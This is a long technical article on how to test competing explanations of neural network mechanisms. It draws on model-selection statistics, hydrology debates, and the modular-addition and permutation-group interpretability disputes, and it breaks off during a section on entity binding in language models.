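Suppose that under a precise hypothesis, each swap has a 0.5 probability of changing the network's answer. Under a flexible rival, that probability is fixed but unknown, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. If 6 of 10 swaps change the answer, the flexible hypothesis fits better with the probability set to 0.6. But the probability of exactly 6 changes is 0.205 under the precise hypothesis and only 0.091 under the flexible one, which gives every count from 0 to 10 the same probability. The Bayes factor is therefore 2.3 in favour of the precise hypothesis. If 9 swaps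 had changed the answer, it would have been 9.3 in favour of the flexible one.

The difference in BIC between H1 and H2 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about two million in favour of H1. That figure depends on BIC treating the parameters roughly as if the researcher had very little idea of their values beforehand. A researcher with good reasons to expect particular values for H2's parameters could calculate the Bayes factor directly, and it might favour H2.

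So the choice between AIC and BIC depends on the question. If the aim is to predict the network's answers on similar prompts, AIC is more relevant and H2 is the better choice. If the aim is to identify the correct mechanism, BIC is more relevant, but it can lead the researcher to reject a correct, complicated hypothesis when there are too few data for the gain in fit to exceed the penalty for extra parameters. If the researcher tested 2,000 different prompts and H2 kept the same average advantage, its gain would be 40 and its BIC penalty would be 38, so H2 would be better on both measures.

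Duplicated data can also change which hypothesis BIC favours. If the researcher enters each of the original 1,000 prompts twice instead of writing new ones, both log-likelihoods double, *n* becomes 2,000, and BIC now favours H2, although the duplicates add no evidence.

A thousand IOI prompts that share one template and differ only in the names mostly repeat one test. If H2 happens to suit that template, it will gain a little log-likelihood on nearly every prompt, and AIC and BIC will count each gain as separate evidence. Suppose the 1,000 prompts contain only as much information as 100 independent ones. A rough correction is to divide both log-likelihoods by ten, giving −52 for H1 and −50 for H2. AIC is then 108 for H1 and 124 for H2, so both AIC and BIC favour H1.

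A better solution is to write many templates, fit the hypotheses on some and compare them on the others. Neither formula is then needed, because a more flexible hypothesis has no automatic advantage on prompts that were not used for fitting. This is also the only practical option for a trained alignment map. Specifying a rotation of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream takes 294,528 numbers, far too many for either formula to be meaningful with 1,000 prompts. For very small networks, another approach is to use compact proofs, which favour explanations that allow a short proof of the network's accuracy.

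### Predictions that could have failed

Hydrologists often quote James Kirchner's 2006 call for models that get "the right answers for the right reasons". He warned that a model with many adjustable parameters can fit the river record even if its assumptions are unrealistic. He proposed building models with so few parameters that they might fail a test, and then testing them harder. The absurd river model that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues paired with an LSTM is an example of the problem, because it gave good answers even though its stores did not work the way any catchment does.

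A risky prediction is one that would probably be false if the explanation were wrong. The researcher should write it down before running the experiment, and it should concern inputs or interventions that weren't used to develop the explanation. The rival explanation should also predict a different result. Suppose a result has a probability of 0.90 under H1. If its probability under the rival, H2, is 0.85, observing it multiplies the odds of H1 against H2 by only 1.06. If its probability under H2 is 0.05, observing it multiplies those odds by 18, about as much as fifty independent results of the first kind combined.

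Interventions can rule out explanations even when ordinary performance cannot. Méloux and colleagues describe a network with one true-or-false input, *X*. Two components, A and B, each copy *X*, and the output is true if either of them is. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, as do a circuit containing only B and a circuit containing both. Choosing the smallest circuit does not decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable. But if a researcher sets A to true while *X* is false, the network's output becomes true, whereas the circuit with only B predicts false. Setting B to true rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both components.

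A single overall score can hide such results. Suppose two hypotheses make the same prediction on 950 of 1,000 prompts and different predictions on the other 50. Both are right on 900 of the 950. On the other 50, one is right 40 times and its rival 10 times. Their overall scores are 94 and 91 per cent, but their scores on the 50 prompts where they differ are 80 and 20 per cent. The researcher should report the scores on those 50 prompts separately.

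Overall scores can also hide errors that cancel out, which is one reason Clark and colleagues recommend a separate diagnostic for each process in a catchment model. They quote a warning by the hydrologists George Kuczera and Stewart Franks that modelling may become "a sterile curve-fitting exercise" unless modellers examine a model's internal variables. For an induction circuit, separate diagnostics would check whether the first-layer head records the preceding token, whether the second-layer head attends to the matching position, and whether it copies the right token from there. If the copying step gave the wrong token but another route to the output made up for it, overall accuracy could stay high, and only the copying diagnostic would reveal the problem.

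### Choosing one explanation or keeping several

Sometimes several explanations pass all these tests, and hydrologists have argued for years about what to do then. Keith Beven and colleagues keep every model that is good enough, using Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE). They run a model with many different parameter values, score each run, and discard the runs that score below a threshold. They then make predictions with the rest, giving more weight to those with better scores. Clark and colleagues object that both the score and the threshold are subjective.

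Beven's best argument, in *Causal models as multiple working hypotheses about environmental processes* (2012), is that standard likelihoods treat errors in environmental data as random and therefore greatly exaggerate the differences between models. For example, rain gauges are sparse and may miss much of a storm. The error also affects later predictions, because the model's soil will be too dry when the next storm arrives. A good model can end up with a likelihood close to zero just because the rainfall data were wrong.

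The example of H1 and H2 shows how large the exaggeration can be. Over 1,000 prompts, H2's likelihood is about 485 million times H1's, before any penalty for parameters. Yet H2 gave the network's actual answers a probability of 61 per cent on average, and H1 gave them 59 per cent, which most people would call a tie.

A further problem, which Beven emphasises in *On hypothesis testing in hydrology*, is that likelihoods rank models but never reject all of them. If the network in our example was choosing between two names, pure guessing would have a log-likelihood of −693. Neither H1 nor H2 is a very good explanation, but comparing likelihoods still ranks one of them first. Beven prefers to decide what counts as acceptable before running any model, based on the errors in the observations, and to accept that every model might fail. In one of Beven's examples, modellers ran a water-quality model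 five million times and had to make the limits of acceptability 5.3 times as wide to keep the best 1,001 runs.

Beven, Page and colleagues (2024), in *UPH Problem 20*, applied such limits to a flood model of the River Kent in north-west England. According to the data, more water left the catchment during the largest flood on record than fell on it as rain. This is impossible, so no model that conserves water could reproduce it. The researchers therefore based their limits on how much the ratio of river flow to rainfall had varied in similar past storms. All 100,000 sets of parameter values failed when they had to stay within the limits at every time step. The researchers then allowed timing errors of up to two hours, compared time steps in order of flow, and let each set miss the limits up to 5 per cent of the time. With these changes, 2,064 sets passed at flows above 10 cubic metres per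 second. None of these had an efficiency above 0.9, although some of the 100,000 did. The models with the best overall scores often poorly predicted the flood peaks, which were what the researchers cared about.

Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia (2012) also make a good case in *Reply to comment by K. Beven et al*. They point out that most early GLUE studies used the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency as their score, which also involves assumptions about errors, but GLUE does not spell these out or offer a way to test them. A formal likelihood may start from poor assumptions, but the modeller can compare the assumed errors with the actual ones and then improve the likelihood. They also cite experiments with artificial data in which GLUE consistently underestimated the uncertainty of its predictions. They see little reason to trust a method on real rivers if it fails when the right answer is known.

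The two sides also disagree about how the methods are related. Beven, Smith and Freer (2008), in *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, describe formal Bayesian methods as a special case of GLUE, suitable for modellers willing to make very strong assumptions about errors. Clark and colleagues call this a misrepresentation and see GLUE as an incomplete version of Bayesian methods.

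They do agree that rejecting models is useful and that some subjective judgement is unavoidable. Clark and colleagues want modellers to state and test their judgements, and to reject components rather than whole models. A bad percolation equation can cause a model to be rejected even if its account of surface runoff is excellent, and two bad equations can compensate for each other so that both are kept. Neither GLUE nor a likelihood that uses only the river's flow protects against these outcomes.

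Part of Beven's argument does not apply to trained networks. Researchers can read activations exactly, so they cannot blame a poor fit on measurement error or use that error to decide how much misfit to tolerate. The warning about likelihoods still applies, because a simplified explanation will make systematic errors, often on particular kinds of sentence. A sensible compromise between Beven's limits and Clark and colleagues' separate tests would be to set a limit in advance for each claim in an explanation, perhaps based on how much scores vary between templates or types of ablation. Researchers would then reject the claims that fail and report every explanation that passes. Méloux and colleagues likewise recommend reporting all equally good explanations instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

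A statistical test can also include the option not to choose. Prieto and colleagues developed one for catchment models in 2021, using 624 FUSE structures that combine 19 equations for seven processes. They estimated the probability of each structure from its BIC, then averaged over all the structures containing a given equation to get that equation's probability. An equation counted as dominant only if its probability was at least 0.75, which made it at least three times as probable as all its rivals combined. To check that the result did not depend on a few structures, they recalculated the probabilities for 10,000 random resamples. The test made no choice unless the equation met the threshold in nearly all of them.

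To find out how well this worked, Prieto and colleagues generated artificial river flows from a known model and added errors of three sizes. They ran 1,050 trials, counting each process separately. Whenever the test chose an equation, it chose the right one. It declined to choose in 14 per cent of trials, and this rate rose with the size of the errors:

| Errors in the flow data | No choice, all processes | No choice, percolation |
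|---|---|---|
| Small | 8% | 34% |
| Medium | 16% | 78% |
| Large | 20% | 90% |

The perfect record was partly due to favourable conditions. The true model was always among the 624 candidates, and the artificial errors had exactly the form the test assumed. The chosen equation was sometimes wrong in the later study, where conditions were harder.

On six years of real data from the Leizarán, a river in northern Spain, the test selected an equation for four of the seven processes. With twelve years of data, it also selected one for surface runoff but no longer selected one for the upper soil layer. The other three selections stayed the same, so the longer record did not contradict any earlier selection.

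### Measuring a test's error rate

Networks with a mechanism that researchers built in serve the same purpose as artificial rivers. Tracr converts a short algorithm directly into the weights of a transformer, and it produced the two hand-coded networks in Shi and colleagues' study. InterpBench instead trains networks to implement a chosen circuit, so the correct circuit is still known but the weights look more like those of ordinary networks. MIB mainly uses ordinary language models, whose mechanisms nobody fully knows, so it is more useful for comparing methods under realistic conditions than for measuring how often they are wrong.

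With a planted circuit, a researcher can measure how often a test rejects the true explanation and how often it accepts a false one. To measure the second rate, the researcher has to write plausible false explanations of the same network, such as an algorithm that gives the same answers by different steps, and count how many pass. A test that accepts everything would never reject a true explanation, so a low rate of one error means little without the other rate.

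The number of networks also matters. Both of Shi and colleagues' hand-coded circuits passed all three strict tests, which is encouraging, but a test that wrongly rejected half of all true circuits would still pass both a quarter of the time. A researcher would need about 59 independent planted networks, with no mistakes, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a test rejects fewer than one true explanation in twenty. Shi and colleagues also did not measure how often their preservation and localisation tests miss a real discrepancy and so pass a bad circuit.

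A test that works well on planted circuits may not work on ordinary networks. Tracr's networks have no backup heads unless someone writes them into the program, so by default they can't be used to check how self-repair affects a test. A researcher who expects redundancy in a language model should plant some in the benchmark, for example two routes to the same answer, and check whether the test finds both.

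## Test cases: arithmetic in small networks

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as the hours on a clock do, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. Small networks can learn it from examples, and since 2023 researchers have disagreed about how they do it. A similar disagreement arose over networks that learn to combine permutations. Both kinds of network are small enough to examine completely, so the disputes show what controlled comparisons can achieve in favourable conditions.

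### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised the training pairs. It answered the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around circles. It turns *a* into cos *wa* and sin *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the frequency *k* is a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. It does the same with *b*, combines the two angles into *w*(*a* + *b*), and gives each possible answer *c* the logit

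$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here *α*ₖ is the weight of each frequency. Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is the correct answer. The network used five frequencies, which helps because a wrong answer that scores nearly as well at one frequency usually scores badly at another.

This formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss greatly, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent. These ablations are good evidence that the network relies on those five frequencies, but weaker evidence of how it combines the angles, because a network using another method that ended in similar cosines at the same frequencies would respond similarly.

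### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary learned attention, and the other had constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever they are. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, so that *a* became the point **E**ₐ = (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), but the paper argued that they then processed these points differently.

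The network with learned attention, on this account, uses the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It adds the angles:

$$\big(\cos w(a+b),\ \sin w(a+b)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where *Q* is the logit for answer *c*. Adding angles requires multiplication, since cos *w*(*a* + *b*) equals cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*. Attention can multiply because it scales values by proportions, and both can depend on the input.

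The network with constant attention uses the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two points:

$$\frac{\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line it is. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. The network can compute them with ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. The logit is then approximately

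$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The two formulas differ only in the first factor, which depends on the distance between *a* and *b*. On an ordinary clock face, these four sums all have the answer 2:

| Sum | Clock logit for 2 | Pizza logit for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 + 10 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and the Pizza algorithm gives every answer a logit of zero. Using several frequencies largely solves this problem. For example, modulo 59, a pair of numbers 29 apart has a factor of only 0.03 at frequency 1 but 1.00 at frequency 2.

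Zhong and colleagues derived two measurements from these formulas. The first compares a logit's gradients with respect to **E**ₐ and **E**ᵦ. These gradients are equal in the Pizza algorithm, because only the sum of the two points matters, but generally differ in the Clock algorithm. The second, distance irrelevance, runs from 0 to 1 and is low if the correct answer's logit depends mainly on the distance between the inputs.

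| | Constant attention | Learned attention | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 99% | 33% | High for Pizza, lower for Clock |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 | Low for Pizza, high for Clock |

The gradient result for constant attention is weaker evidence than it looks, because constant attention adds the two points in equal parts, which nearly guarantees symmetrical gradients. Zhong and colleagues therefore use this measurement to rule out the Clock, and rely on distance irrelevance to identify the Pizza. The result for learned attention does not quite match a pure Clock. Differentiating the Clock formula gives a similarity of cos *w*(*a* − *b*) for each pair, which averages zero over all pairs, but the network scored 33 per cent.

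The best evidence for the Pizza algorithm came from an ablation. Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network's embeddings and removed everything else. The Pizza formula then explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they did the same to the network with learned attention, its accuracy did not depend on the distance.

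They also varied the attention gradually. If *M* is a head's learned attention pattern and *J* is the constant one, the network used

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

with the attention rate *α* anywhere from 0 to 1. This is a well-designed structural comparison, since it changes one element in small steps. At a fixed width, networks with low attention rates had Pizza-like measurements and those with high rates had Clock-like ones, with a fairly sharp change between them. In wider networks the change came at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention.

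The experiment shows that the strength of attention affects what a network learns. It is weaker evidence that there are exactly two algorithms, because only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task had clearly circular embeddings, and Zhong and colleagues left the rest out of their main analysis. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12 per cent. Some networks near the transition between the two algorithms may also have combined them, using the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others.

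### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025, with several authors in common, argue that the networks share an algorithm, but they mean different things by it.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that a whole number below 91 can be recovered from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be in the list 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and also in the list 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10. A network adding modulo 59 cannot split the problem exactly, because 59 is prime, but it can do something similar with frequencies, each of which puts different numbers next to each other. At frequency 1 the neighbours of 10 are 9 and 11, and at frequency 20 they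 are 7 and 13. Neurons at each frequency respond to a range of neighbouring answers, and the correct answer is the one that all the ranges share.

McCracken and colleagues found that first-layer neurons fit this description in transformers with constant attention, transformers with learned attention and networks with no attention. Replacing the neurons' activations with fitted waves mostly preserved accuracy. The account also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and their measurements across a wide range of moduli matched this prediction.

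This does not contradict Zhong and colleagues, because McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template that different circuits can carry out, including the Clock and the Pizza. The template is hard to refute because, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof, any neuron whose response is a wave will satisfy their theorem about neighbouring answers. The prediction about the number of frequencies is therefore the better test of the account, but it cannot distinguish the Clock from the Pizza.

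Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a claim about mechanism. They argue that networks with learned attention also use the Pizza's vector addition, and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Their argument starts from the input to a first-layer neuron, which is usually close to

$$\cos(wa+\phi_L) + \cos(wb+\phi_R)$$

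where the two phases *φ* determine which values of *a* and *b* the neuron responds to most. If the phases are equal in every neuron, the layer receives only the sum of the two points, and its inputs form a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the phases vary independently, the layer receives both points separately and its inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case gives the single circle that the Clock algorithm requires.

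They trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs, *a* and *b*, activated each neuron most. For comparison, they included one network design that adds the two embeddings and another that keeps them separate. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together on the circle, which indicates nearly equal phases. On a measure of the difference between these patterns, the two kinds of transformer were 0.03 apart, while the two comparison designs were 0.29 apart. They also examined a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the Clock. For the group of neurons they plotted, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the inputs formed a disc.

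That last result is hard to reconcile with a pure Clock, since it comes from one of the networks in dispute and concerns the step on which the two accounts differ. The claim that the networks are the same is less well supported. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the gradient measurement and found a difference of 0.78 between the two kinds of transformer, which they label very strong in their table. They also report that a few neurons in networks with learned attention respond directly to the sum of the inputs, and they describe attention as a weak source of multiplication. Part of the remaining difference could come from training, since they used a learning rate three times as high and a weight decay 25 times as strong for learned attention.

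The dispute is therefore partly about the level of description and partly about mechanism. McCracken and colleagues offer a more general description that is compatible with two mechanisms, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues deny that the second mechanism exists. The evidence suggests that learned attention adds some multiplication to a computation that is mostly vector addition, so the networks probably differ in degree. It is still unclear why the supposed Clock network kept its accuracy at every distance when only one circle remained.

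An interchange intervention could help settle this. The researcher would replace the part of the post-attention activations that belongs to one frequency with the same part from another pair that has an equal sum but a different distance between its numbers. On the clock face, for example, 5 + 9 could replace 1 + 1. If the network adds angles, the replacement should change nothing. If it adds vectors, that frequency's contribution to the correct logit should halve.

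Work from 2026 has mostly pursued other questions. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* uses a map from a torus to a circle to predict which small changes to the embeddings will make a network fail, and confirms that efficient attacks target the frequencies the network uses. The Clock and the Pizza use the same frequencies, so this result does not favour either. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) examines why training produces these waves, because their ability to solve the problem does not explain why a network learns them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces how training gradually removes unneeded frequencies. The last two papers study two-layer networks without attention, so they cannot show what learned attention contributes.

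*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) finds that the weights in some networks are closer to square waves than to smooth ones. It extracts the phases from networks trained with many wrong labels and uses them to build idealised networks. The idealised networks were 95.8 per cent accurate, while the originals were 0.4 per cent accurate. This shows that the phases were present in the original weights, but the idealised networks perform too much better than the originals to be a faithful account of how the originals behave.

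### Combining permutations

A permutation is a way of rearranging things. Five cards in a row have 120 permutations, including the one that leaves every card in place. Carrying out one permutation and then another has the same effect as a single permutation from the 120, and every permutation can be undone. When we combine three or more in a given order, how we bracket them doesn't change the result. Mathematicians call a collection with these properties a group, and they call this one *S*₅. The numbers under modular addition also form a group, a simpler one in which the order of the two inputs doesn't matter.

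Several researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to take two permutations and output their combination. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the results through representations. A representation assigns a matrix *ρ*(*a*) to each member *a* of the group, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members:

$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$$

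The simplest useful representation of permutations, the sign representation, assigns +1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. The standard representation assigns a different four-by-four matrix to each of the 120 permutations.

On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with every possible answer *c*. The logit for *c* is the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of *ρ*(*a*)*ρ*(*b*)*ρ*(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the inverse of *c*. The trace is largest when *c* is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), so Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case.

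In one network trained on *S*₅, the sign and standard representations explained 85 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing the standard representation of the product from the hidden neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from guessing evenly among the 120 answers. Removing the representations of the two inputs made no difference. These ablations show that the output depends on the standard representation of the product, but not how ReLU neurons multiply four-by-four matrices. Chughtai and colleagues worked out this multiplication explicitly only for one-dimensional representations.

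Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experimental set-up and reached a different conclusion. They explained the network through cosets, such as the set of 24 permutations that move the card in position 1 to position 4. A neuron for this coset receives one number that depends only on where the first permutation sends position 1, and another that depends only on which position the second permutation sends to 4. If these are the same position, the combined permutation moves the card from 1 to 4, and the two numbers cancel. The neuron is therefore active only when the combined permutation is outside the coset, and it favours answers outside the coset. Many neurons of this kind can rule out every answer but one.

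Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts correctly described individual neurons. Every network they examined had neurons that fitted a single representation and were also nearly constant on cosets. Neither account specified how the neurons work together.

Their own account supplies this. In the case of the standard representation, suppose that each of the five positions has a fixed number, *f*. For each possible move from position *s* to position *t*, there is a neuron that computes

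$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big[f(j') - f(j)\big]$$

where *j* is the position to which the first permutation sends *s*, and *j*′ is the position that the second permutation sends to *t*. When the neuron is active, it lowers the logits of all answers that move *s* to *t*, relative to the others. There are 25 possible moves, and all 25 neurons use the same five values of *f*.

The correct answer never loses by this rule, because it matches each position *j* with an equal *j*′. A wrong answer matches the five positions *j* with the five positions *j*′ in some other order. If the values of *f* are all different, at least one match must go from a lower value to a higher one, so every wrong answer loses at least once. The neurons thus find the combined permutation without explicitly multiplying matrices.

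Wu and colleagues' account also explains why networks learn the standard representation of *S*₅ much more often than another representation whose matrices are the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Under this account, the standard representation needs 25 neurons and the other needs 100. Across all the representations of *S*₅, the fewer neurons a representation needs, the more often networks learn it.

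### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts with compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. A researcher who understands a network should be able to use the explanation to prove that the network is accurate without testing every input. The proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. An explanation does well if this minimum is close to the true accuracy and the proof takes much less computation than testing every input.

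For the group networks, the proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation and the network's weights to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a margin by which the idealised network's correct logit is certain to exceed all the others.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones, in a way that would reduce this margin.
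4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

Suppose the idealised network's logit for the right answer is 5 higher than its logit for any other answer. If differences between the real and idealised logits can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 7, the real network may still be right, but the proof cannot count that pair as correct.

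A good explanation reduces the work in the second step. Under Wu and colleagues' account, the idealised network has the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so it only has to be calculated once. In the third step, a calculation based on the weights, which takes less computation, limits how far the real network can differ from the idealised one. Because the proof always accounts for this difference, a wrong explanation can produce a low bound but not a false guarantee.

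Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on *S*₅ from different random starts and applied the method to each:

| Explanation | Networks with a bound of at least 95% | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Representations (Chughtai and colleagues) | None obtained | None obtained |
| Cosets (Stander and colleagues) | 0% | 0% |
| Shared values of *f* (Wu and colleagues) | 45% | 50.4% |

They could not obtain a useful bound from the representation account alone, which leaves the multiplication step mostly unspecified. The proofs for their own account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. The saving is modest for a group of 120 elements, but it grows in proportion to the group's size.

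The average bound of 50.4 per cent is misleading, because most bounds were either close to 100 per cent or exactly zero. When Wu and colleagues examined the networks, they found that 45 of the 100 departed visibly from their explanation. In some, the values of *f* differed between neurons, and in others, some of the 25 combinations were missing. The average bound among the other 55 was 91.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues could therefore use the method to find where their explanation failed, even though all the networks had the same architecture and training task.

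Wu and colleagues tested every explanation on the same 100 networks and by the same standard, which made the comparison fair in one important way. But they also had to translate their rivals' coset account into a proof, and there is no fixed procedure for doing that. They made worst-case assumptions wherever the account left something open, and they concede that some of these may have been harsher than necessary. The bound of zero therefore shows that the account, as they formalised it, leaves out too much to guarantee the network's accuracy, but not that the account is false.

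Causal interventions have the opposite weakness to compact proofs. A successful compact proof is strong evidence for an explanation, whereas a successful intervention may be weak evidence for it, though a failed one can count strongly against it. Stander and colleagues tested their coset account by intervening on the network, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction.

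By late 2026 the original disagreement had largely narrowed to what happens in the networks that Wu and colleagues could not explain, and whether their account extends to other groups. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) addresses the second question by analyzing mathematically whether two-layer networks trained on any finite group learn its representations. A positive result would not by itself be evidence against the coset account, since the same neurons can fit both accounts. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the representation account to multiplication modulo *n*, where multiplying by some numbers cannot be undone. It finds that the network handles different classes of numbers separately, and that representations within each class explain a substantial part of its logits.

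Nobody can yet predict which representations a given network will learn. Chughtai and colleagues found that the learned representations varied between random initializations, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the probability of learning each one as an open problem. An explanation of one network may therefore describe the right kind of algorithm for another but the wrong components.

### Why small arithmetic tasks are easier

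Researchers can test every possible input in these tasks. Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 input pairs, which a computer can run in moments. The inputs are also varied enough to distinguish between competing explanations, unlike the four inputs to the XOR networks, which failed to rule out thousands of explanations. Researchers cannot test every input to a language model, so any comparison depends on which prompts they choose.

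The candidate explanations also come from mathematics. Group theory described representations and cosets long before anyone trained these networks, much as older catchment models supplied the process equations for FUSE. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) points out that researchers can check a proposed circuit against an algorithm they already know, but also cites the group dispute as a reminder that experts still disagree. No comparable theory describes how a network should answer a question about history.

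Each account of modular addition also gives a formula for the logits. The Clock and Pizza formulas differ by one factor, which a researcher can calculate for every pair of inputs before running the network. By contrast, most explanations of language models predict only that a component should matter or that a score should fall.

Small arithmetic networks take little compute to train, so researchers can train hundreds of copies. Wu and colleagues did this and found that their explanation covered about half of them. Studying only one network could have led them to conclude that it covered all or none. Because each network does only one thing, an idealised network can also account for its entire computation, whereas a circuit in a language model shares its layers with many other behaviours. Compact proofs depend especially on this complete account, because anything the explanation leaves out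 increases the possible difference between the real network and the idealised one, and in a large model that difference could easily exceed the margin.

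## Test cases: retrieval, in-context learning and addition in language models

Researchers have tested rival explanations against each other thoroughly for how language models recall details from a passage, less thoroughly for how they learn from examples in a prompt, and hardly at all for how they add numbers.

### Recalling which food goes with which person

After reading that Ann loves ale and Joe loves jam, a language model can say what Ann loves. To do this, it has to keep track of which food goes with which person, a task called entity binding. Earlier studies, some with only two or three pairs, concluded that the model finds the person's position in the list and retrieves the food at that position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this positional mechanism against two alternatives. In the lexical mechanism, the model looks for the food attached to the name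 in the question. In the reflexive mechanism, an earlier step has already picked out the food, and the model uses a pointer to that word to find it in the text.

To separate the three, they paired texts like these:

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
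| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They then did an interchange intervention, copying the residual stream at the last token from the second text into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. If the copied activations hold the second position, the model should answer "jam". If they hold the name Ann, the model should look up Ann in the first text and answer "ale". If they hold a pointer to "pie", it should answer "pie". If the copied activations don't matter, the answer remains "tea".

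Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all ten of their tasks on two of the models, but only two tasks on the other seven. Most lists had 20 groups of items. In Gemma-2-2B, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle, where the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism predicted.

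Of the other two, the lexical mechanism was stronger when the question asked for the last item in a group, and the reflexive mechanism was stronger when it asked for the first. This makes sense because the model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" before it reaches "tea", so it cannot store "tea" alongside "Tim" to answer "Who loves tea?" later.

The positional mechanism became less reliable in the middle of the list as Gur-Arieh and colleagues increased the number of groups from 3 to 20. In a list of two or three, almost every group is at one end, so the earlier studies had few inputs on which the positional account could fail. Longer lists also contain more words, so they padded the shorter lists with filler sentences to match their length. The pattern stayed much the same, so the number of groups matters more than the number of words.

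The reflexive mechanism predicts "pie", but "pie" is also the correct answer to the second text, so the copied activations might have contained the finished answer instead of a pointer to it. To test this, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which does not appear in the original text. The model did not answer "cod", as expected if it had received a pointer to a word it could not find. When they copied the activations one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so it could name a food absent from the original text.

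### When a mixture is more than extra flexibility

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms into a formula for the logit of the item in group *i*:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

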